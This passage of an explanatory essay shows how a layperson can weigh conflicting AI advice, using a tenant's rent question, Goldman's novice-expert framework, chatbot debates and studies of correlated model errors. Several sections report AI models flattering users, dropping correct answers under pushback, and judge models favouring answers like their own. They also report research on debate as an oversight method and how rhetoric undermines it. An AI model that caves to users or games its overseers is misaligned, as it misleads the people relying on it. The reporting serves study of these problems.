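Naveed and Fain ran a similar test on 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both parties of blame in 63 percent of them, the mildly sycophantic version in 41 percent, the baseline in 25 percent and the objective version in 19 percent. The strongly sycophantic version was about 3.2 times as likely as the objective one to clear both sides, but the baseline was only 1.3 times as likely. Asking one question from both sides can therefore help to expose a strongly sycophantic system, but the tenant would have to do this with many questions to tell two ordinary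 systems apart. Some of the objective version's 19 percent may be conflicts in which neither party was to blame, whereas the tenant's question about the rent leaves less room for both sides to be right.

Another method, which needs only one conversation, is to ask the model to consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell significantly when a prompt led the model to do this. That prompt contained ten worked examples, far more than most users would type, so a short request may not work as well.

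None of these experiments had users apply such tests and then choose between systems, so it is unknown whether the tests lead people to better advisers. A system that gives the tenant and the landlord the same answer may still be wrong. If both of the tenant's systems pass, she still has two conflicting answers.

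## Questioning the systems and letting them argue

So far the tenant has compared the two systems' answers without letting either system respond to the other. Goldman puts the experts' arguments first on his list of evidence and describes two ways a novice could learn from them.

In direct argumentative justification, a novice believes an argument's conclusion because she has become justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. A tenant might manage this if an answer depended only on the wording of her tenancy agreement, but most arguments about housing law contain too many esoteric premises.

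In indirect argumentative justification, the novice judges how well the experts argue. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other never rebuts hers. Goldman thinks the novice may take this "dialectical superiority" as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound. The novice infers greater expertise because it best explains the better performance, then infers that the expert with greater expertise is more likely to be right. Both inferences can fail, because practice in debating might explain the performance instead, and the better expert may be wrong about this question.

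### A debate between two chatbots

The tenant can stage such a debate between her two chatbots in an evening.

1. She opens a new conversation with each system, asks whether a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken, and requests the reasons as a numbered list.
2. She pastes each list into the other conversation. She introduces it as an argument she has come across and doesn't reveal whether she agrees, since a system might otherwise side with her.
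3. She asks each system to answer the list point by point, to quote the exact words of any law or guidance it relies on, and to link to the page.
4. She marks the points that received no real answer, then opens the links and looks for the quoted words.

Suppose one system argues for withholding rent based on a section of a housing statute, and the other objects that this section covers only buildings the council has declared unfit to live in. The first system replies with two good paragraphs about a landlord's duty to keep the heating working. The tenant needs no legal training to notice that nobody disputed that duty and that the objection is still unanswered. Because of the objection, she also knows to open the statute and check whether the section mentions a council.

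Goldman's sign is harder to find with chatbots than with people. A human expert who has no answer may fall silent, but a chatbot will produce a rebuttal to almost any objection if the user asks for one. The tenant therefore learns very little from the number of rebuttals and has to check whether each reply answers the objection. She will miss failures that only a lawyer would notice and any error that both systems share.

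### Experiments with lay judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed such debates for a different purpose, to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, in much the same position as Goldman's novice, picks one. The hope is that false claims, with an opponent there to expose them, are harder to defend than true ones.

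In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, some people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

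Two later experiments used claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 and 68 participants, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used statements about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. It had 507 participants spread over five conditions, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. In all three studies people chose between two options, so guessing would score 50 percent.

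| Study | Debate: before | Debate: after | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 60 percent in the first row is the accuracy of people who had no help. Debate improved accuracy in every study, but much less for real-world claims than for the stories. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people started out doing worse than chance, so about half of the improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. After the debate, they still chose the wrong statement four times in ten.

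People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Khan and colleagues found that verdicts held with at least 75 percent confidence were right 94 percent of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined their debate data with data from groups that went on to discuss the debate, verdicts held with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all verdicts. If the tenant reads the whole exchange and still feels unsure, she should probably treat the question as open.

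The comparison with a single adviser makes debate look more useful than it would be in practice, because real advisers are not wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a model that was right on 75 percent of them, and they knew it was usually right. Half read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This made them no more accurate overall, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Someone with one good adviser may therefore gain little from hearing the other side. The tenant has more to gain, because she already knows that at least one of her advisers is wrong.

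Hearing both sides can also protect a person who starts out right. In the COVID-19 study, participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser, but in only 9 percent of debates.

None of these three experiments with people tests Goldman's inference from a better performance to greater expertise, because the same model argued both sides and neither side was more expert. If people picked the right answer more often, it was because the case for it was stronger or easier to check. The tenant's two systems are different models, and one may be better at arguing. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between different models, with an AI model as the judge. Arguing for the right answer gave a debater an advantage, but the strongest predictor of its persuasiveness was which model it was.

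The tenant can allow for this by copying the experiments and asking each system to argue for withholding the rent in one conversation and against it in another. If the case against withholding is stronger whichever system makes it, a difference in skill between the systems is unlikely to be the reason. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people choose.

### When argument favours the truth

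Debate works best when the judge can check what the debaters claim. Khan and colleagues repeated their experiment with an AI judge and without the quotations, and accuracy fell because debaters arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it saw both quotations and arguments. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

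Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges on nine sets of questions and found a similar pattern. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, most judges did better with a debate than on their own. Debate helped little or not at all on questions without such an article, including ones in mathematics and science. Much of its benefit may therefore come from supplying facts that the judge lacks. The tenant's systems can quote statutes and official guidance to her, but they may have nothing to quote about how her local court treats such cases.

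The judge also has to check the arguments for itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31 percent with one.

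Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. In the story experiment, people who could question the debaters did no better than people who only read the transcript. The tenant can therefore probably stop after one exchange of objections and spend her remaining time on the links.

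She should look for the passage that would settle the disputed point, because a general search may only reassure her. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A novice can't depend on a third AI system to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

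Rhetoric has more influence when the judge can't check the claims. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to influence how people read the rest, without changing the facts of the story. The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

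The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opposing speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The tenant can let the other AI respond by pasting a suspiciously impressive paragraph into that conversation and asking what is wrong with it.

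### Standing firm and giving way

When the tenant shows each system the other's case, one of them may change its answer, but that alone doesn't settle the question.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how models respond when a user disagrees. They put 210 questions to 14 models and then challenged the answers with prepared objections, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". An AI model classified the 32,340 replies, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with those a person gave.

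About 85 percent of the replies included some validation of the user, such as praise or an apology, but 65 percent kept the original claim unchanged. Even among the replies with an explicit apology, 59 percent kept it. The tenant should therefore ignore phrases such as "you're absolutely right" and compare the new answer with the old one.

The tenant should not treat a referral to a lawyer as a concession either. When users challenged legal advice, 49 percent of replies pointed them to an outside authority, compared with 6 percent for factual questions in general. Models were more likely to keep their recommendation when users challenged the evidence behind it than when they challenged it in other ways. But only 12 percent of all replies named a specific source. The models could not search the web, so ordinary chatbots may do better, but she should still ask for sources explicitly.

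The models differed greatly, and the more capable ones were not consistently firmer. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. The study does not show whether models abandon their claims more readily when they are wrong, because about 96 percent of the initial answers to the factual questions were right and the advice had no agreed correct answers.

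When a system drops an answer under questioning, that is evidence against the answer only if the system drops wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by asking models "Are you sure?". One model corrected seven wrong answers and replaced only two right ones with wrong ones, so a changed answer was a good sign that the first had been wrong. Another corrected ten and replaced nine right ones, so a change was little better than chance as a sign of error. A third model's right answers fell from 133 to 67 after the question.

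Other results suggest that expressing doubt without giving a reason often does harm. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges made models drop correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept only 57 to 69 percent of its correct answers, depending on how the user questioned them. The tenant will learn more from a specific objection, because she can then see whether the system gives a reason for changing its answer and whether she can check that reason.

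She can also test how easily each system gives up a correct answer. She pastes in a clause of her tenancy agreement that she understands well, asks what it means, and tells the system that its correct answer is wrong. If it drops the correct reading without a reason, she should give little weight to any change in its answer about the rent. If it keeps the correct reading, she can give a later change somewhat more weight. The test is only a rough guide, since Alnasser and colleagues found that the same kind of challenge could affect a model differently depending on whether the user had asked for a fact, an explanation or advice.

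## When several AI systems agree

The tenant asks a third system, which says that she may withhold the rent. Two systems (A and C) now say yes and one (B) says no, but Goldman argues that a majority can be worth no more than a single opinion.

### The guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes because he believes it. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question when a thousand followers agree with him. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible from four people than from one if none of them has checked it.

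He proves the point with the likelihood ratio. For A's answer alone, the ratio is:

P(A says yes | yes is right) ÷ P(A says yes | yes is wrong)

Here P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". When C says yes too, the tenant multiplies this by a ratio for C, which takes A's answer into account:

P(C says yes | A says yes and yes is right) ÷ P(C says yes | A says yes and yes is wrong)

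If C blindly follows A, both probabilities in C's ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and C's answer changes nothing. If C repeats only some of A's yeses, say 40 percent of both the right and the wrong ones, both probabilities are 0.4 and the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

C's agreement with A therefore adds weight only if C is more likely to agree when A is right than when A is wrong. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. Full conditional independence means that A and C agree only because each responds to the truth.

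A source can meet Goldman's condition in two ways, both of which give it a chance to avoid the other source's mistake. It can reach its answer by a separate route, like a witness who saw the same event from another window. Or it can examine the other source's reasons, look for objections, and agree only if the objections fail. The tenant hoped for this second kind of agreement when she had her systems criticise each other's arguments.

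The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they are not. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties. He concluded that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

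### What a second yes is worth

Suppose A and C are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions like the tenant's, and she first gives each answer a 50 percent chance. A yes from A has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 20, or 4, which raises the probability of yes to 80 percent. How much a yes from C then raises it depends on how often C is wrong when A is wrong.

| When A is wrong, C is also wrong | Both right | Both wrong | Likelihood ratio for two yeses | Probability that yes is right |
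|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| 60% of the time | 72% | 12% | 6 | 86% |
| 100% of the time (C echoes A) | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

In the middle row, A is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and C is wrong in 12 of those. C's other 8 errors fall where A is right, which leaves 72 cases in which both are right. The ratio is 72 divided by 12, or 6. A and C agree in 84 cases, compared with 68 if their errors were independent, but each agreement is weaker evidence that their answer is right.

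B still says no. If B is also right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the others', its answer divides the odds of yes by 4. With two systems saying yes and one saying no, the probability that yes is correct is then 80 percent if A and C err independently, 60 percent in the middle case, and 50 percent if C echoes A.

### Coady's objection

Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, using his example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who believe everything she says about the weather may be good judges of forecasters even if they forecast badly themselves. A novice who learns that they trust her has more reason to believe her forecast that tomorrow will be cold. Coady thinks Goldman's calculation leaves this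 out because it treats the novice's opinion of the forecaster as fixed.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the best reply. In its example, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. An onlooker who doesn't know what Chad thinks of Beth can infer from the matching answers that he probably trusts her. If she already knows that he does, she learns nothing new from his copied answer. The evidence is Chad's good opinion of Beth rather than his agreement with her, and that opinion would have counted just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam.

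Coady is therefore right that followers can give a novice evidence, but that evidence is about the guru, and she should count it only once, however many answers the followers repeat. Suppose a software company has built a legal assistant, C, on A. If the company compared A with other models first, its choice is some evidence that A is reliable. Once the tenant has allowed for that, C's yes about the rent gives no further evidence that A's yes is correct.

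A copier's agreement is stronger evidence if the copier also checks the answer. Barnett supposes that Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50 percent chance of finding and correcting any mistake in it. If Beth is right 80 percent of the time and Chad never changes a right answer, then when they agree, they are right 89 percent of the time.

Barnett's general test is whether someone could have predicted the agreement. If she could have been certain of it beforehand, the two opinions count as one, even if the sources never copied each other or met. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all reach the same verdict on every chicken, so a million of their verdicts are worth no more than one. The same could be true of AI systems from rival companies.

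### Why AI systems make the same mistakes

Two AI products may agree simply because they run on the same underlying model, and customers can't always tell this from the names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

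Even distinct models share much of their training text, so if many websites wrongly state that tenants may always withhold rent, several models may learn the mistake. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web contains so much of it. Systems that search the web before answering may open the same page. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead almost anyone, however they learned the subject.

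It is unclear how much each cause contributes, partly because companies keep the details of their training private. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mention shared data and text written by other models as possible explanations for the similar replies they found, but they could not test either explanation.

### How often their errors coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often than others, by about two percentage points in the smaller group and seven in the larger. More accurate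 models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so they will seem alike even if they have nothing in common. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

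similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. If a key marks a wrong answer as correct, strong models that all reject it appear to share an error. As a model makes fewer real errors, such cases make up a larger part of its apparent errors.

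Studies suggest that the problem persists in newer systems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a group of 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another. That is only about 3 percent, but far more than one would predict from how often pairs of models err together. The models may have given different wrong answers. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems.

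*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI models that had to pick the better of two responses. A correlation of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that they always coincide. (The middle row of the tenant's table has a correlation of 0.5.) Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among models in Google's Gemini family. A standard formula converts such a figure, r, into the number of independent sources that n correlated ones are roughly worth:

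effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For all six leading models in the study, the correlation r was 0.44, so together they were worth about 1.9 independent models. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth less than 2.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models may never reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to zero.

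*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the study closest to the tenant's problem. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. A novice doesn't know in advance which model is best, so a vote may still serve her better than picking one at random.

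*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and contrasted this with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison is indirect, because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Also, an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters worked separately.

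Agreement can still be useful, especially when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models from different families that each solve a problem once without seeing the others' work. Unless the models share an error, their wrong votes are spread across different answers while votes for the right answer add up. Choosing varied models also helps. On all ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models that seemed to produce their answers in different ways reached fewer wrong majority verdicts than equally capable groups. The reduction ranged from 0.2 wrong verdicts per 100 questions on one benchmark to 4.3 on another, where the varied groups also left more questions undecided.

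On questions with no single right answer, similar replies are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions and scored how similar the replies were. Different models' replies to the same question scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while randomly paired replies scored 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to one question will resemble each other. They found that replies to the same question typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Some similarity remained beyond what the shared question explained, but neither team compared the models with people.

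Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and roughly 80 percent of the replies compared time to a river. If the tenant asks three systems how to approach her landlord and all suggest the same first step, that step may simply be the most familiar idea.

### Asking one system several times

The tenant could ask A again in a new conversation instead of consulting a third system. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the answer may change. But the answers come from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and they overlap even more than answers from different models.

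*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two estimates from the same model and 0.59 for estimates from two different models. By the formula above, 30 estimates from one model are worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.7.

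Asking the same system repeatedly can even make the tenant more likely to end up with the wrong answer. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to a particular yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time. If she asks 11 times and takes the majority answer, she will be wrong about 75 percent of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that on hard questions a majority vote among one model's answers can be less accurate than a single answer.

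Consistency is still weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 per question from each model and set-up tested. The correlation between how consistent the answers were and whether the most common one was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Consistency was least useful for the most consistent leading model, which gave the same answer more often without being more accurate.

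The tenant will therefore learn more from a changed answer than from a repeated one. If she asks A in five new conversations and it answers yes in three and no in two, she knows that it has no settled answer and that its first yes was partly luck. If it answers yes in all five, she should be only slightly more confident than she was after its first answer.

### What disagreement tells her

When two equally accurate systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50 percent chance of being right, regardless of how much their errors usually overlap. So a system that is right 80 percent of the time overall is right only half the time when an equally accurate system contradicts it.

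Disagreement is a useful warning, but shared errors make it rarer. When A is wrong, C disagrees 80 percent of the time if the two err independently, only 40 percent of the time in the middle row of the table, and never if C repeats A's answers.

A further system asked which of two answers is right may favour the one from the system most like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

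### Choosing a more independent source

A less accurate source can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent. In the middle row of the table, C's yes multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because C agrees with 90 percent of A's right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. An independent source that is right only 60 percent of the time would also multiply the odds by 1.5. One that is right 70 percent of the time would raise the probability of yes from 80 to 90 percent, more than C does.

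Choosing a system from another company is a sensible start, but the results above suggest that it often makes little difference. A different kind of model, such as one that anyone can download and run, may help more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of these downloadable models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. This result comes from one benchmark, and the tenant would still need to know that such a model was reasonably accurate on housing law.

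She can better guard against mistakes the systems share by consulting a source that reaches its answer in another way. One such source is the housing statute, even if A has already quoted it. Barnett points out that an original document can be worth having after one has seen a photocopy, though a photocopy adds nothing to the original. She could also ask a local tenants' advice service, whose staff may have seen how nearby courts treat broken heating. She should ask the staff how they know, since an adviser who has just asked a chatbot adds little.

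*The value of independence between experts* similarly argues that experts who bring a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false claim together. Barnett shows that agreement between sources with complementary strengths can be worth even more than agreement between independent ones, because complementary sources rarely make the same mistake. A chatbot that is reliable on the statutes and an adviser who knows the local court might complement each other in this way. If both tell the tenant that she may withhold the rent, their agreement should count for more than the same answer from several chatbots.

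## Track records a layperson can check

So far the tenant has judged her two systems by what they tell her about the rent. She could also find out how often each has been right before. Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence, but he sees a puzzle in it. To score an adviser's old answers, the tenant has to know which ones were right, and as a novice in housing law she doesn't. If she did, it seems she wouldn't need an expert for those questions.

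Goldman's solution is that a novice can later check some answers she can't judge today, such as the prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that she has a way of knowing these things, even if they don't know what it is. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know how to fix her car can see that it runs again after a mechanic has worked on it. To judge a treatment for an illness, a novice also needs to know whether the patient recovered faster than untreated patients do.

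A correct answer is less likely to be luck when the question has many possible answers. Goldman's examples are a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands and the engineers who first landed a spaceship on the moon. Suppose one of the tenant's systems names the boiler part that has failed, and the engineer later confirms it. With invented figures, a system that knows boilers names the right part 90 percent of the time, and one that guesses among 50 equally likely parts does so 2 percent of the time. This one success multiplies the odds that the system knows boilers by 45 (the likelihood ratio, 90/2). If the question had a yes-or-no answer, a guesser would be right half the time, and the ratio would be only 1.8.

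The tenant's main difficulty is that both of her systems do better than guessing. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, each right answer from a system multiplies the odds that it is the better one by only 1.125. A wrong answer halves those odds, but both systems seldom give one. She can therefore detect a fraud from a short track record, but she needs a long one to choose between two good advisers.

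### When the outcome shows

Fields of advice differ in how soon an outcome shows and how clearly it reveals whether the advice was right.

| Advice | When the outcome shows | Why it may not settle whether the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Minutes to days | The fault may have cleared by itself |
| Forecasts | Usually on a date known in advance | A single event cannot show that a 70 percent chance was the right estimate |
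| Law | Months or years, often never | Many disputes end without a ruling |
| Health | Days to decades | People recover, or fall ill, for other reasons |
| Moral advice | Perhaps never | People who disagree about the advice may also disagree about what a good outcome is |

The tenant's question is among the harder ones to check. If she withholds the rent and the landlord repairs the heating the next day, she still doesn't know whether the law allowed her to withhold it, because he may have just wanted to avoid a quarrel. Moral advice is even harder to check. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to tell a friend a painful truth can see whether the friendship survives, but telling the truth might have been right even if it ended the friendship.

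Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. The tenant is better off because she can create a record in an evening, using a test few lawyers would agree to take. She can describe disputes that courts have already decided, ask both systems who should win, and compare their answers with the rulings.

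However, those rulings may be in a system's training text or available to it online. A right answer would then show that the system can recall or look up a ruling, which is useful but different from working out how a court would treat a new case. The tenant can reduce the problem by choosing very recent rulings, leaving out the names and switching off web search.

### How many answers are needed

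Statisticians usually design a comparison around two risks. The first is finding a difference where none exists, which they commonly limit to 5 percent (the significance level). The second is missing a real difference. They often accept a 20 percent chance of that, which gives the test 80 percent "power". For two systems that are right 90 and 80 percent of the time, a standard approximation gives the number of answers to check from each:

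n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the scores vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between the systems. Because the gap is squared, small differences need very long records. Distinguishing a system that scores 90 percent from one that scores 88 percent takes about 3,800 answers from each, while distinguishing 95 percent from 60 percent takes about 20.

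The tenant can save work by asking both systems the same questions, so that neither scores higher just because it got easier ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help her tell which system is better, so only their disagreements matter. The more errors the systems share, the fewer questions she needs.

| When the better system is wrong, the other is also wrong | Questions to put to both | Questions on which they disagree |
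|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | about 200 | about 52 |
| 60% of the time | about 140 | about 25 |
| 100% of the time | about 75 | about 8 |

The last column shows how many correct answers she has to look up if the questions are yes-or-no, since she can skip every question on which the systems agree. When systems share errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but it is easier to find out which system is better. To find out how accurate the better system is, she also has to check some of the answers on which the systems agree.

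These numbers suit a researcher who wants to publish a finding, but the tenant has to pick one system by Friday, and weaker evidence is better than none. Suppose she knows that one system is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, but not which is which, and that their errors are independent. If she checks ten answers from each, the better system will score higher 62 percent of the time and the worse one 16 percent; otherwise they will tie. If one scores higher, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 that it is the better system.

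A layperson should be careful about trusting a perfect score on a short test. A system that is wrong 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of answering 20 questions correctly. Twenty right answers therefore don't rule out an error rate that would worry someone whose home depends on the advice.

### Forecasting contests

Outsiders can check an AI system's record most easily in forecasting, because the questions have dates and the answers become public. Even there, a high hit rate alone proves little. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a perfect score is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He proposes matching forecasters against one another and including groups whose abilities people already have some sense of.

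The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between human forecasters and AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, compared with 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93 percent of the time, so the summer contest gives no reason to think that the professionals were better. It doesn't prove that the teams are equal either.

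On another benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI systems likely forecast as well as superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

A novice still has to choose among bots that differ greatly in skill. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Someone who picked a bot at random, having heard only that AI now forecasts about as well as professionals, could easily get a poor one.

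A layperson should not simply pick the bot that won last season's contest. If 274 bots answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, we would expect about one of them to get all eight right. Real contests have more questions and most bots do better than coin tosses, but the best score among many entrants is usually partly due to luck. Doing well again the next season is much better evidence of a bot's skill.

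### New versions and settings

If the tenant checked two answers a week, she would need well over a year to check 140, and the companies would probably have replaced both systems by then. Goldman suggests a partial answer when he argues that novices who have verified certain experts can plausibly infer that the people those experts train have similar abilities. A new version of a model is somewhat like a trainee, since the same company usually builds it with similar methods.

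Recent results give this inference some support. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. It included an older and a newer version of four model lines, and the newer version gave consistently right answers more often in all four. But the size of the improvement varied. Claude Fable rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol line from 79.1 to 86.9 percent between 6.1 and 6.2. The tenant may therefore be able to use an old version's record to estimate the least to expect from a new one, but not to judge which of two new versions is better.

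Even a single version's performance can vary with its settings. With many models, the user or the company can choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent at its highest setting and 35.3 percent at a low one. A record compiled at the highest setting may not describe the system on the tenant's phone.

Companies also change products in ways that have little to do with a model's ability. States United twice asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about voting and checked the answers against official sources (*AI and Elections*, 2026). In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the testers found no errors from either. The second round covered three states instead of six, so the questions may also have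 been easier.

Google changed its format in the middle of that second round. In late January its summaries averaged about 225 words. From around 2 February, many answers about elections consisted of nine words and a list of links. Part of Google's perfect score may reflect this change, since a list of links makes few claims that could be wrong. The new format was also less helpful to voters, because none of its answers mentioned the state's official election website, while 56 percent of Google's earlier answers did. Summaries returned on a few days in February before disappearing again, so someone who had tested the product couldn't be sure what it would look like a week later.

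### The same question in other words

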